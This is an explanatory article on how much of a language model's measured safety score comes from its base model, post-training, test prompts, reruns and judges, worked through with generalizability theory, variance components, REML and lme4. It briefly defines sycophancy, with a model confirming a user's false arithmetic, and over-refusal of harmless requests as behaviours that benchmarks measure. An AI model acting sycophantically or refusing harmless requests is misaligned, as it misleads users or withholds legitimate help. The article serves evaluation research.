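# How Much of a Language Model's Measured Safety Behavior Comes from Its Base Model, Its Post-Training, the Prompt and the Judge

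## What does it mean to divide the variation in a safety score among its sources?

A safety score is a number that sums up how a language model behaves on a set of test cases. A common one is the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines. Developers cite such scores when they release a model, and auditors cite them in advice on deployment. The scores are partly facts about the model, as most readers take them to be, but they also depend on many choices by the people who built and tested it. A different choice at nearly any point could have changed the score. Dividing the variation in a safety score among its sources means asking how much of the difference between scores is associated with each of these choices.

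Suppose an evaluator tests a model's safety behavior and measures a refusal rate of 70%. The model being tested, called the target model, began as a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. The base model's developers chose a data recipe, meaning the pretraining corpus and how to filter, deduplicate and mix it. They then carried out a pretraining run, one complete training from start to finish. A second run on the same data with a different seed would have produced a somewhat different model, because the seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Post-training then turned the base model into an assistant. It includes all training after pretraining, such as supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

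The evaluator's choices also contribute to the variation. An item is one test case, such as one harmful request, and most items allow several wordings that should test the same thing. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a rerun (the same prompt to the same model with the same settings) can produce a different answer. The last source is the judge, which is the person, classifier or language model that labels the answers.

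The choice of judge alone can change a safety score substantially. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected answers from 13 open models and scored the same stored answers with the procedures of five safety benchmarks. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer labeled about 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four labeled roughly 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. JailbreakBench had the strictest standard, since its judge calls an answer unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, whereas the ForbiddenQuestions judge counts almost any reply that engages with the question. The test prompts also affect the score. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work in which one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across benchmarks of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

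### Refusal, sycophancy and robustness

A refusal rate means little without knowing what the model refused. For this reason, XSTest, a widely used set of prompts, separates plainly harmful requests from harmless ones that look harmful. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) explains in its audit of safety benchmarks that the first group measures correct refusal and the second measures over-refusal. A high refusal rate is therefore desirable only for the harmful requests.

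Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment, though definitions vary. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several, from repeating a user's preferred answers to doing whatever makes the user happy in the short term. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. If a user states that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that confirms the figure shows sycophantic agreement. A model that tells the user "You are fantastic" shows sycophantic praise, and would do so even if the user's answer were right. Agreeing with a correct claim is not a fault, so a grader has to know whether the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore labels every user claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is.

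Robustness is how well a model keeps refusing harmful requests when someone disguises or rephrases them. A jailbreak is a prompt that someone writes to get around a model's refusals. Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with innocent changes of wording, but the two need separate treatment. A robustness test measures how much the refusal rate changes when an attacker rewrites a request, while a change caused by an evaluator's innocent rewording is unwanted variation in the measurement.

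### A worked example with four models

Suppose a laboratory has two base models, A and B, and two post-training recipes, 1 and 2. It applies each recipe to each base model and measures how often each of the four resulting target models refuses the same set of harmful requests. The figures are invented.

| Refusal rate (%) | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
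| Base model B | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Mean | 85 | 55 | 70 |

Variance, the usual measure of how spread out numbers are, is the average of their squared distances from the mean. The four rates differ from their mean of 70 by 20, 0, 10 and −30 points. The squares of these differences are 400, 0, 100 and 900, so the variance is their average, 350.

Each of those distances has three parts. Models built on A average 80, which is 10 above the overall mean, and models built on B average 10 below it. Models trained with recipe 1 average 15 above the mean, and those trained with recipe 2 average 15 below. If the effects of the two sources added up, A1 would score 70 + 10 + 15 = 95. It scores 90, and the 5-point shortfall is the interaction, the part of a result that depends on a particular combination of sources rather than on each source separately.

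| Target model | Distance from 70 | Base model part | Recipe part | Interaction part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | +20 | +10 | +15 | −5 |
| A2 | 0 | +10 | −15 | +5 |
| B1 | +10 | −10 | +15 | +5 |
| B2 | −30 | −10 | −15 | −5 |
| Average square | 350 | 100 | 225 | 25 |

The bottom row shows how the variance is divided. Of the total of 350, the base model accounts for 100 (29%), the recipe for 225 (64%) and their interaction for 25 (7%). The squares add up exactly because the parts are uncorrelated across the grid, so the cross terms cancel. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, uses the same split for models' success rates on test items.

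Switching from recipe 1 to recipe 2 lowers refusal by 20 points on A and 40 points on B. Without an interaction, it would lower refusal by 30 points on both. A laboratory that tried the recipes only on A would underestimate how much recipe 2 lowers refusal on B.

This division depends on how the grid is laid out. Two sources are crossed when every level of one is paired with every level of the other, as here. They are nested when each level of one occurs within only one level of the other, as when A gets recipes 1 and 2 while B gets recipes 3 and 4. If the same four numbers came from a nested layout, the base model part would still be 100, but the 225 and the 25 would be combined into a single part of 250 for "recipe within base model". Even the 100 would be uncertain, since the gap between A and B could come from their different sets of recipes. With only A1 and B2, an analyst would see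 a gap of 50 points and could not assign any of it to a particular source. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, uses "the problem of one" for a related case, in which a source of variation has only one condition and its effects are mixed up with those of another source.

A source is fixed when only the levels tested are of interest, and the arithmetic above treats both sources as fixed. A source is random when its levels represent a larger population, such as all base models of a certain size. Two base models are a very small sample of such a population, and estimates for the population require different formulas from the simple averages used here.

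The 64% is post-training's share of the variance among these four models, not the portion of refusal that post-training causes. The calculation leaves out their common average of 70, so a cause that acts equally on all four adds nothing to the variance, however important it is. If both base models learned from the same web text what a dangerous request looks like, every refusal in the table might depend on that knowledge, but its share would still be zero. The shares also depend on which models are compared. If recipe 2 had been closer to recipe 1, post-training would have accounted for less of the variance.

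### Generalizability theory

Educational testers face the same problem with essay marks, which depend on the student, the topic and the marker. In classical test theory, the standard account for much of the twentieth century, the observed score is X = T + E, where T is the true score and E is a single error term that includes every source of error, such as a harsh marker or an unlucky topic. Generalizability theory splits E into separate terms, so that X = T + E₁ + E₂ + …, and estimates the size of each source of error.

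Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) set out the idea in a paper that recast reliability as how well one can generalize from one observation to a universe of observations. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, traces the groundwork to technical reports from 1960 and 1961 and finds earlier influences in work by Ronald Fisher and others between 1920 and 1955. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam published the full statement in their 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020) reports that most researchers date generalizability theory from that book. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is the later extended treatment.

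The 1972 book starts from the observation that a decision maker rarely cares about the particular questions, tester or moment. Cronbach and his coauthors speak of a universe of observations, "any of which would have yielded a usable basis for the decision" (quoted in Shavelson and Webb, *Generalizability Theory*, 1981). A person's average over that universe is the universe score, which replaces the true score.

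Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* introduces the theory's vocabulary through a fictional investigator, Mary Smith, who wants to measure how well people write. The people are her objects of measurement, the things she wants to tell apart. Essay prompts and raters are her facets, sources of variation in the measurement, because she could have used different prompts or raters and might have gotten different scores. All the prompts and raters she would accept make up her universe of admissible observations. She decides what to include in this universe. She might accept only college instructors as raters, while another investigator might want high school teachers, and results for one group may not hold for the other.

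Smith first runs a generalizability (G) study, in which a sample of people answer a sample of prompts and several raters mark every answer. From it she estimates variance components, the variance that each source or combination of sources adds to a single score. Her estimates are 0.25 for persons, 0.06 for prompts, 0.02 for raters, 0.15 for the person-prompt interaction, 0.04 for the person-rater interaction, zero for the prompt-rater interaction, and 0.12 for everything left over. So people differ a good deal in which prompts suit them, and raters disagree rather little.

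A D study (D for decision) uses those components to predict the precision of a planned evaluation. For one prompt and one rater, the components other than persons add up to an error variance of 0.39. Smith calculates that with three prompts and two raters it falls to 0.12. Another investigator, Sam Jones, would use the same three prompts every time, which makes prompts a fixed facet, and his error variance is 0.05. His error variance is lower because he generalizes only to those three prompts, not because his data are better, so he cannot say anything about how people would write on other topics.

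In safety testing, the target model takes the place of the person whenever the purpose is to compare models. Items, wordings, reruns and judges are the facets. Base model and post-training are sources of variation within the object of measurement, since they are reasons why one target model really does differ from another. They are not facets of the test or sources of error in it. An evaluator therefore hopes to find variance like the whole 350 in the worked example, because a test that showed no differences among A1, A2, B1 and B2 would be useless for choosing between them. Variance from the judge is unwanted. A study of where safety behavior comes from has to consider both kinds of variance, but it must not add a training stage's share to a judge's share as if both were flaws in the test.

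The same factor can be the object of measurement in one study and a facet in another. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the theory to language models that rate how appropriately second-language learners express themselves. There the learners' responses are the objects of measurement, and the models and prompts are facets. Someone comparing judges' severity would treat the judge as the object of measurement.

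A facet such as the judge can shift every model's score equally or change the models' order. If a judge recognizes 10 points fewer refusals in every model of the worked example, the order stays the same, but B1 drops from 80 to 70 and fails a rule that requires 75. If the judge instead misses the polite style of refusal that recipe 1 teaches, and only A1 and B1 lose 15 points each, B1 falls to 65, behind A2 at 70. Generalizability theory calls errors that change the order relative error. Absolute error includes these as well as errors that shift all scores together. Only relative error matters for ranking models, but both kinds of error can change whether a model meets a pass mark.

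### Reliability and validity

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is whether a score would repeat under other acceptable conditions. Validity is whether the score measures what its users think it measures, in this case safety. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. A thermometer whose readings vary at random is neither reliable nor valid, so reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

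Benchmark studies often skip even the necessary step of checking whether a difference between results could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A perfectly repeatable safety score can still mislead. A model that declines every request, including harmless ones, will refuse 100% of harmful requests under any wording, with any competent judge and on every rerun, but few people would call it a safe and useful assistant. *Safety, or Just Capability?* looked for this pattern in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. Across 17 models, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and willingness to answer XSTest's harmless prompts was +0.01. This is evidence against blanket refusal as the explanation of high scores, but 17 models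 are too few to rule it out.

A safety score may also combine several tendencies. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether one underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain results on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful prompts. They fitted statistical models to the results of 81 language models on 398 items to predict which items each language model would pass. The best version with a single tendency had a prediction error (log-loss, lower is better) of 0.322 on results held back from the fitting. A version with three tendencies, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, reduced the error to 0.258. Two models with the same HarmBench score may therefore be good at refusing different things. This is a reason not to treat the total score as a measure of one trait, though the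 finding might differ in another pool of models.

Benchmarks often define safety loosely. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, an external regulation or a societal standard. It also found that 68% test single exchanges, although people use language models over many turns.

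In generalizability theory, the boundary between reliability and validity depends on the claim being made. Brennan, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, shows this for one rater and one essay prompt. If the claim covers only that prompt, a person's special aptitude for it is part of what the test measures. Using Smith's figures, the stable part is then 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 out of a relevant total of 0.56, a coefficient of 0.71. If the claim covers writing in general, the 0.15 for special aptitude counts as error and the coefficient drops to 0.45. Kane treats the narrow inference as a matter of reliability and the broad one as a matter of validity. Standardizing a test, for instance by using a single wording for every harmful request, improves the first coefficient but not the second.

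Even a broad universe of judges can share an error. If every judge that an evaluator would accept mistakes the same evasive answer for a refusal, the judges agree, so the judge component stays small and the error remains in the score. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the general point that reliability analysis does not detect systematic bias. Finding such bias requires comparing the labels with a standard from outside the set of judges.

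## How are the shares calculated?

The four-model grid held one refusal rate per target model, so simple averages were enough to divide its variance. In most evaluation data, each score comes from a particular model, item, wording and judge, all of which can shift it at once. Analysts therefore use a mixed-effects model, an equation in which every score is an overall average plus one shift for each source. It is called "mixed" because it can include both fixed and random sources. The analyst estimates the shift for each level of a fixed source, but for a random source estimates only the variance of the shifts, called its variance component.

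### An equation for one score

Suppose a judge rates how fully an answer refuses a harmful request, from 0 for full compliance to 100 for a flat refusal. The rating X is

X = μ + B + P + BP + S + I + W + J + TI + TW + TJ + IJ + E

T stands for the target model, one combination of base model, post-training recipe and seed. Two letters together stand for an interaction. The table explains each term and gives invented values for one answer from A2, the model made from base model A and recipe 2.

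| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Average over all models, items, wordings, judges and reruns | 70 |
| B | Base model: models built on A refuse more than average | +10 |
| P | Post-training: recipe 2 lowers refusal | −15 |
| BP | Base model × post-training: recipe 2 lowers refusal less on A than on other base models | +3 |
| S | Training seed: this copy refuses a little more than others trained the same way | +2 |
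| I | Item: the request sounds innocent, so most models comply | −12 |
| W | Wording: this phrasing sounds more alarming than the others | +3 |
| J | Judge: this judge is strict and gives low ratings to all models | −8 |
| TI | Target model × item: A2 is unusually careful about this subject | +5 |
| TW | Target model × wording: the alarming phrasing affects A2 less than other models | −1 |
| TJ | Target model × judge: the judge often misses A2's polite style of refusal | −4 |
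| IJ | Item × judge: the judge is less strict on this subject | +2 |
| E | Rerun noise: this answer happened to be firmer than A2's usual one | +3 |
| X | The rating | 58 |

The first five values add up to 70, which was A2's refusal rate in the grid, where the interaction part for A2 was +5. If the laboratory trained A2 only once, that +5 combines a real interaction (+3 here) with random variation from that training run (+2), and the two can't be separated using the grid.

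The same equation works for sycophancy if the rating measures how far an answer agrees with a user's false claim. P is large if one recipe rewarded agreeable answers more than another. I is large for false claims that sound plausible. A model that accepts false claims about medicine but rejects them about arithmetic has a large TI, and a judge that scores politeness as agreement has a large J.

Published statistical models use parts of this equation. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analyzed 350,000 ratings by language-model judges, using terms for the system under test, the item, the judge, all their interactions and the rerun. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses terms for the item, the prompt wording, the model and the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are).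 Messing treats items and wordings as random but models and temperature as fixed, because researchers usually choose a judge on purpose and do not want to generalize to other judges. Anand wants to generalize to other judges and treats those in the study as a sample from a wider set. Both choices are defensible, but "judge share" means something slightly different in each study.

If the random shifts are independent of each other, their variances add up to the total variance of a single score, and the shares can be calculated as in the four-model grid. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, computed shares this way for 16 language models that rated mathematics lessons. They measured error as the squared gap between a model's rating and a measure of how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in that error. Much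 of the rest was common to all the models, which they take as a sign of shared pretraining. A comparison of finished models cannot test that explanation directly, because it does not vary pretraining while holding post-training constant.

### Ten models and four judges

Most of the terms drop out of a small design. Suppose 10 target models each answer the same harmful requests once, and 4 judges label all the stored answers. Each cell of the resulting 10 × 4 table holds one refusal rate in percent. The equation shrinks to

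X = μ + T + J + R

where R, the residual, is whatever the model's shift and the judge's shift do not explain.

The classical way to estimate the components is analysis of variance, which starts from mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared distances divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of distances that are free to vary. For example, the distances of ten model averages from their mean must add up to zero, so only nine are free. The figures below are invented.

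| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3,780 | 9 | 420 | σ²(R) + 4σ²(T) |
| Judges | 1,980 | 3 | 660 | σ²(R) + 10σ²(J) |
| Residual | 540 | 27 | 20 | σ²(R) |

The last column gives the average value each mean square would have over many repetitions of the study, with σ² standing for a variance component. The first row is derived from each model's average over the four judges. This average is the sum of μ, the model's own shift T, the average of the four judges' shifts and the average of four residuals. The same four judges score every model, so their average shift is identical for all ten models. The model averages therefore differ only because of T, with variance σ²(T), and the averaged residuals, with variance σ²(R)/4. Their variance should be about σ²(T) + σ²(R)/4. The mean square for models counts each average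 once per judge, so its expected value is four times this sum, or σ²(R) + 4σ²(T).

The same reasoning gives the second row, with ten models in place of four judges. In the third row, subtracting the model and judge averages from each cell and adding back the overall average removes T and J, leaving only residuals.

The analyst then sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves:

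- σ²(R) = 20
- σ²(T) = (420 − 20) / 4 = 100
- σ²(J) = (660 − 20) / 10 = 64

The variance components total 184, so models account for 54% of the variance, judges for 35% and the residual for 11%. Taking the square root of each component converts it back to percentage points. Models typically differ from the average by about 10 points and judges by about 8, and the residual adds about 4.5.

Without the subtraction, noise would be counted as real differences between models. The ten model averages have a variance of 420/4 = 105, and 5 of that is noise that has not averaged out. Stanford AIMS Lab calls the approach the method of moments and derives the same formulas for models and test items. *Generalizability Theory in R* (Huebner and Lucht, 2019) gives a fictional example with six people and four test items that readers can use as a check. Its mean squares of 8.90 for people, 25.44 for items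 and 1.28 for the residual give variance components of 1.91, 4.03 and 1.28, so items account for 56% of the variance and people for 26%.

The 100 for models still combines the effects of base model, post-training, their interaction and the seed. An analyst can split it by similar subtractions if the ten models form a crossed grid, such as five base models each trained with the same two recipes. Such a grid also violates the earlier assumption that the ten models are independent draws, because models built on the same base tend to resemble each other.

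Anand had a similar problem with 42 systems, which were 14 models each run under three prompt configurations. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, differences between prompt configurations of the same model accounted for 56% of the apparent variance between systems. MT-Bench therefore distinguished between models less well than the first analysis suggested.

### Ranking models and checking a pass mark

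Two coefficients summarize how far an evaluator can trust the scores. Both divide the variance between models by that same variance plus error, so both run from 0 to 1. With n judges per model, the generalizability coefficient, which counts only relative error, is

Eρ² = σ²(T) / [σ²(T) + σ²(R)/n]

and the dependability coefficient, which counts absolute error, is

Φ = σ²(T) / [σ²(T) + (σ²(J) + σ²(R))/n]

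The first therefore suits a ranking and the second a pass mark. For the ten models the results are as follows.

| Judges per model | Relative error | Eρ² | Absolute error | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.83 | 84 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.95 | 21 | 0.83 |

A single judge therefore ranks these models fairly well but estimates their refusal rates poorly. Its estimate of a model's refusal rate is typically off by the square root of 84, or about 9 points. With four judges, the typical error falls to about 4.6 points.

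The gap between the coefficients comes entirely from σ²(J), the differences in strictness between judges. If one judge scores two models, the difference between their scores is

(μ + T₁ + J + R₁) − (μ + T₂ + J + R₂) = T₁ − T₂ + R₁ − R₂

The judge's shift J cancels in the difference between the two scores, however strict the judge is. J remains in each score, so a uniformly strict judge made B1 miss the pass mark in the four-model example but left the ranking unchanged. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond classical metrics*, a guide to these methods for researchers who record brain and body signals, that the two kinds of error are equal when the averages do not differ across conditions, so the two coefficients would be the same if the judges were equally strict.

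A judge's leniency cancels out only if the same judge scores both models. If each developer grades its own model with its own judge, the judges are nested within the models, and a model may rank first because its judge was lenient. In Huebner and Lucht's formulas for nested designs, relative and absolute error are equal, so with the figures above, the coefficient for ranking models would drop from 0.83 to 0.54. Comparisons of refusal rates from two companies' release documents have this problem unless the companies used the same judge.

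The percentages also depend on whether they describe one score or an average. Averaging over four judges shrinks the judge component from 64 to 16 and the residual from 20 to 5, while the models' component stays at 100. Models then account for 83% of the variance, compared with 54% for a single judge's scores in the same data.

Published shares can differ for this reason alone. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences between test scenarios were the largest component of the variance in a single MT-Bench score. But in the benchmark's overall score, which averages over many scenarios, differences in judges' strictness accounted for more than 94% of the variance. Messing found a similar pattern in ratings from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Rerun noise was a large component of the variance for a single item but contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average.

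In a full evaluation, the main terms in the relative error are σ²(TI) divided by the number of items and σ²(TJ) divided by the number of judges. Adding items does not shrink the second term, which greatly affects how an evaluator should spend a budget.

### What the residual contains

Each cell of the 10 × 4 table has one score, so the residual of 20 includes both the interaction TJ and noise that would change if someone repeated the measurement. Statisticians call these two sources confounded because the data cannot separate them. In any fully crossed design with one score per cell, the interaction of all the sources is confounded with the noise. In Hardy and Kim's study, the confounded interaction was the four-way interaction of transcript, rating task, model and prompt.

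The distinction matters because repeating measurements reduces only the noise. Suppose an evaluator keeps one judge and averages ten repeated measurements. If the 20 is an interaction of 5 plus noise of 15, relative error falls to 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 and the generalizability coefficient rises from 0.83 to 0.94. If the interaction is 15 and the noise is 5, relative error falls only to 15 + 0.5 = 15.5 and the coefficient reaches only 0.87.

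Separating the interaction from the noise requires at least two scores per cell. The spread within cells estimates the noise, and the rest of the residual is the interaction. Having the judge rescore the same stored answer captures the judge's inconsistency, while having it score a new answer from the target model also captures the target's randomness.

Anand collected three ratings per cell for this purpose. At first, the service that relayed the requests returned saved copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats, so rerun noise appeared to be zero. Anand noticed the problem only because the study logged an identification code for every response.

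Software packages label the confounded part differently. The R packages that Huebner and Lucht use report it as the residual. When each cell has one score, AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), a program for AI evaluation data, assigns all of it to the interaction. The program then sets the residual to zero and flags it as not identifiable. A reader who overlooks the flag could conclude that the models never vary from run to run.

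A design with only one set of items has a less visible confound. The ten models answered the same set of requests, so a model that happens to be careful about those subjects looks safer in general. This interaction between models and items is included in the models' component of 100 and counted as real differences in safety. It does not appear in the residual, and adding judges would not reveal it. An evaluator could detect it only by analyzing the items separately or adding a second set.

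### Restricted maximum likelihood

The mean-square formulas assume a complete and balanced table, but evaluation data often have missing entries because a judge returns an empty or unreadable reply. Suppose the fourth judge gives refusal rates 12 points below average and the other three each give rates 4 points above average. If the fourth judge fails to label one model's answers, that model's average refusal rate is 4 points too high relative to the other models.

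An analyst who uses mean squares has to deal with missing data first. The AIMS Foundations program stops with an error if any cell is empty. Anand kept only complete blocks of data, which in one part of the study meant dropping a judge and 12 of the 50 items. *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses* (Smith and Kline, 2025) explains older adjustments to the formulas. According to *BUGS in the Analysis of Biodiversity Experiments*, an ecology paper on the same statistical problem, mean squares give unambiguous components only for balanced designs, and statisticians recommend likelihood methods for unbalanced ones.

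Maximum likelihood finds the component values that make the observed scores most probable. It tends to underestimate variances because it doesn't account for the averages being estimated from the same data, and scores are closer overall to their own mean than to the true mean. For example, the scores 60, 70 and 80 have a mean of 70, and their squared distances from it add up to 200. Maximum likelihood divides 200 by three to get a variance of 67. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for the underestimate by dividing by two in this case, which gives 100.

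In larger models, REML first turns the data into differences that do not depend on the fixed effects, then finds the variance components that make those differences most probable. *Mixed-model Log-likelihood Evaluation Via a Blocked Cholesky Factorization* (2025) describes software for fitting such models and calls the REML estimates less biased rather than unbiased.

REML handles empty cells because it fits all the sources together. In the example, the fourth judge's labels for the other nine models show how strict that judge is, and the fit accounts for this for the model with the missing label. For a complete table, REML gives the same estimates as the mean squares if none is negative. In the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the two methods agreed to three decimals on 7,200 simulated ratings. Deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001.

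In real data, labels may not be missing at random. If a judge's safety filter blocks the most harmful answers, the missing labels differ from the rest, and REML cannot fully correct for that.

Many analysts fit these models with lme4, a package for the statistical language R that Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014), in *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, describe in detail. The data need one row per score, with columns for the score, the model and the judge. The formula for the ten models and four judges is

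`refusal ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | judge)`

The sign `~` means "depends on". The first `1` is the overall average μ. The term `(1 | model)` gives each model its own random shift, with variance σ²(T). The term `(1 | judge)` does the same for judges, with variance σ²(J). The formula has no term for the residual because the software always adds one. For the complete table, the output would be 100, 64 and 20.

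A study of training would need a longer formula, with one row per rated answer:

`refusal ~ 1 + recipe + (1 | base) + (1 | base:recipe) + (1 | item/wording) + (1 | judge) + (1 | model:judge)`

Post-training is a fixed effect because `recipe` is outside the brackets, so the output lists the average difference between recipes and gives no variance component for them. The colon in `base:recipe` marks the interaction of base model and post-training. The slash in `item/wording` means that each wording belongs to one item. Bates and colleagues explain that lme4 expands such a term into two, one for items and one for wordings within items. The last term is the interaction of target model and judge. It can be separated from the residual here because each pair of model and judge has many rated answers. In the 10 × 4 table it would duplicate the residual, and lme4 rejects such a term by default.

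### Negative estimates and the Bayesian alternative

Subtraction can give a negative estimate, even though a variance cannot be negative. If the mean square for models had been 12 instead of 420, the models' component would be (12 − 20)/4 = −2. This happens when the model averages differ less than expected from noise alone. When the true component is zero, it happens by chance in about half of all studies, so a small negative estimate usually means that the component is near zero or that the study was too small to measure it.

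A negative estimate can also mean that the equation doesn't fit the data. Suppose the judges rank the ten models from 1 to 10 instead of scoring them. Every judge's average is then 5.5, so the mean square for judges is zero and the estimated judge component is negative. The equation assumes that some judges can be stricter than others, but ranking removes any difference in strictness from the data.

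Analysts commonly report a negative estimate as zero. The AIMS Foundations program does this automatically, and REML software such as lme4 searches only among values of zero or more. Replacing negative values with zero makes estimates of small components slightly too large on average, because it raises the low estimates and leaves the high ones unchanged. Anand uses zero when reporting shares but keeps the negative value when calculating error. Anand considers REML better for a single final analysis but used mean squares because they are much faster for refitting the model hundreds of times.

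Bayesian analysis is another way to avoid negative values. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution for how plausible each component's values are before seeing the data, and gives negative values no probability. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each value is afterward. Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes empirical Bayes, which keeps only the best-supported value of each variance, from full Bayes, which keeps the whole distribution. With full Bayes, an analyst can therefore give a range for each share directly, such as a 95% interval for the judges' 35%. The approach also extends to yes-or-no labels, which need a different form of the equation.

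Bayesian estimation takes more computation and requires choosing a prior, which other researchers may dispute. With hundreds of items, the prior for the item component hardly matters. But four judges provide little information about how much judges in general differ, so the prior can noticeably change the judge component. An analyst can check this by repeating the calculation with a second reasonable prior and reporting both results.

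## How certain are the estimated shares?

In the example of ten models and four judges, judges accounted for 35% of the variance. That estimate depends on how much those four judges differed in strictness, and another four might have differed much more or much less.

### Few judges or base models

If three judges each label 10,000 answers, the evaluator knows each judge's average strictness almost exactly. But the judge component describes how much judges in general differ, and the evaluator has only three averages to estimate that from. Another 10,000 answers would make those averages slightly more precise, while a fourth judge would add new information about how judges vary.

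If judges' strictness follows a normal distribution and the evaluator knows it exactly for each sampled judge, a standard formula gives a 95% interval for the true variance. The table shows the ends of that interval as multiples of the estimate.

| Levels sampled | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 39 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
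| 30 | 0.63 | 1.8 |

A study of two base models therefore sets almost no upper limit on how much base models in general differ, no matter how many requests each model receives. For the four judges, a similar calculation that allows for the residual gives a range of about 19 to 920 for the component estimated at 64. If the other components stay the same, the judges' share could be between 14% and 88%.

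The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* shows the same problem in simulated data. In the simulation, three language models each rate 120 learner responses five times under each of four prompts, for a total of 7,200 ratings on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Source | Levels | Component | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 120 | 1.089 | 0.845 to 1.456 |
| Prompts | 4 | 0.053 | 0.016 to 0.996 |
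| Models | 3 | 0.077 | 0.020 to 4.136 |
| Response × model | 120 × 3 | 0.154 | 0.126 to 0.191 |
| Residual | 7,200 ratings | 0.108 | 0.104 to 0.112 |

The models' component is 4.8% of the total variance. Replacing it with the lower or upper end of its interval, while keeping the other components fixed, changes that share to about 1% or 73%. The upper end is hard to believe because a variance of 4.136 would mean that models typically differ from the average by about two points on a scale from 0 to 5. The interval formula doesn't account for the scale's limits.

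The response-model interaction has a much narrower interval because each of the 120 responses provides another observation of how much the judge models disagree. Relative error depends on interactions and noise, so a study with few judges provides better evidence about how well it ranks models than about whether they meet a pass mark. In the tutorial, one rating from one judge model under one prompt has a generalizability coefficient of 0.74 and a dependability coefficient of 0.67. If the judge models' component were 4.136, the dependability coefficient would fall to 0.19 and the generalizability coefficient would not change. This reasoning assumes that other judge models would disagree about individual responses as much as these three did.

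With few levels, the software may also estimate the variance as zero. *Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) simulated plant heights on two to eight mountains, with about 200 plants per mountain and 5,000 datasets for each number of mountains. The simulated mountains differed, but many of the estimated variances were exactly zero when there were few mountains. The estimates became reasonably stable from about five mountains. Rules of thumb for the minimum number of levels range from five in ecology to 30 to 50 in sociology. An estimate of zero from three judges is therefore weak evidence that judges are equally strict.

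Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, found in simulations that having few levels of a random source affects the estimated average effect of a fixed source less than it affects the estimate of how much the random source varies. For example, a laboratory that tries two post-training recipes on three base models might measure the average difference between the recipes fairly well and still know little about how much base models vary.

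Even the average becomes unreliable if the recipes' effect differs between base models and the analysis ignores this. Oberpriller and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which temperature affected plants differently on each mountain but had no effect on average. A correct test would find a significant average effect in 5% of datasets. An analysis that left out the mountains found one in about 20%, and in about 80% when the mountains differed more.

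### Yes-or-no answers

The equation for a single score used a rating from 0 to 100, but many safety judges only label an answer as a refusal or not. Shifts in percentage points can't simply be added for such labels, because two sources that each add 30 points would bring a 60% refusal rate to 120%.

A logistic model avoids this by adding the shifts on another scale:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = μ + T + I + W + J + …

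Here p is the probability of a refusal, and the left side is its log-odds, measured in logits. A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is 1 logit and 4.7% is −3 logits. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply mixed models of this general kind to 22 language models on three benchmarks.

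The equation has no term for rerun noise, because p already determines how random a yes-or-no answer is. To calculate shares, analysts usually imagine a hidden continuous score, the latent score, which is the right side of the equation plus random noise. The model refuses whenever this score is above zero. The noise has to follow the standard logistic distribution to match the equation, and the variance of that distribution is π²/3, or about 3.29. The judges' share on the latent scale is then

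σ²(J) / [σ²(T) + σ²(I) + σ²(W) + σ²(J) + … + 3.29]

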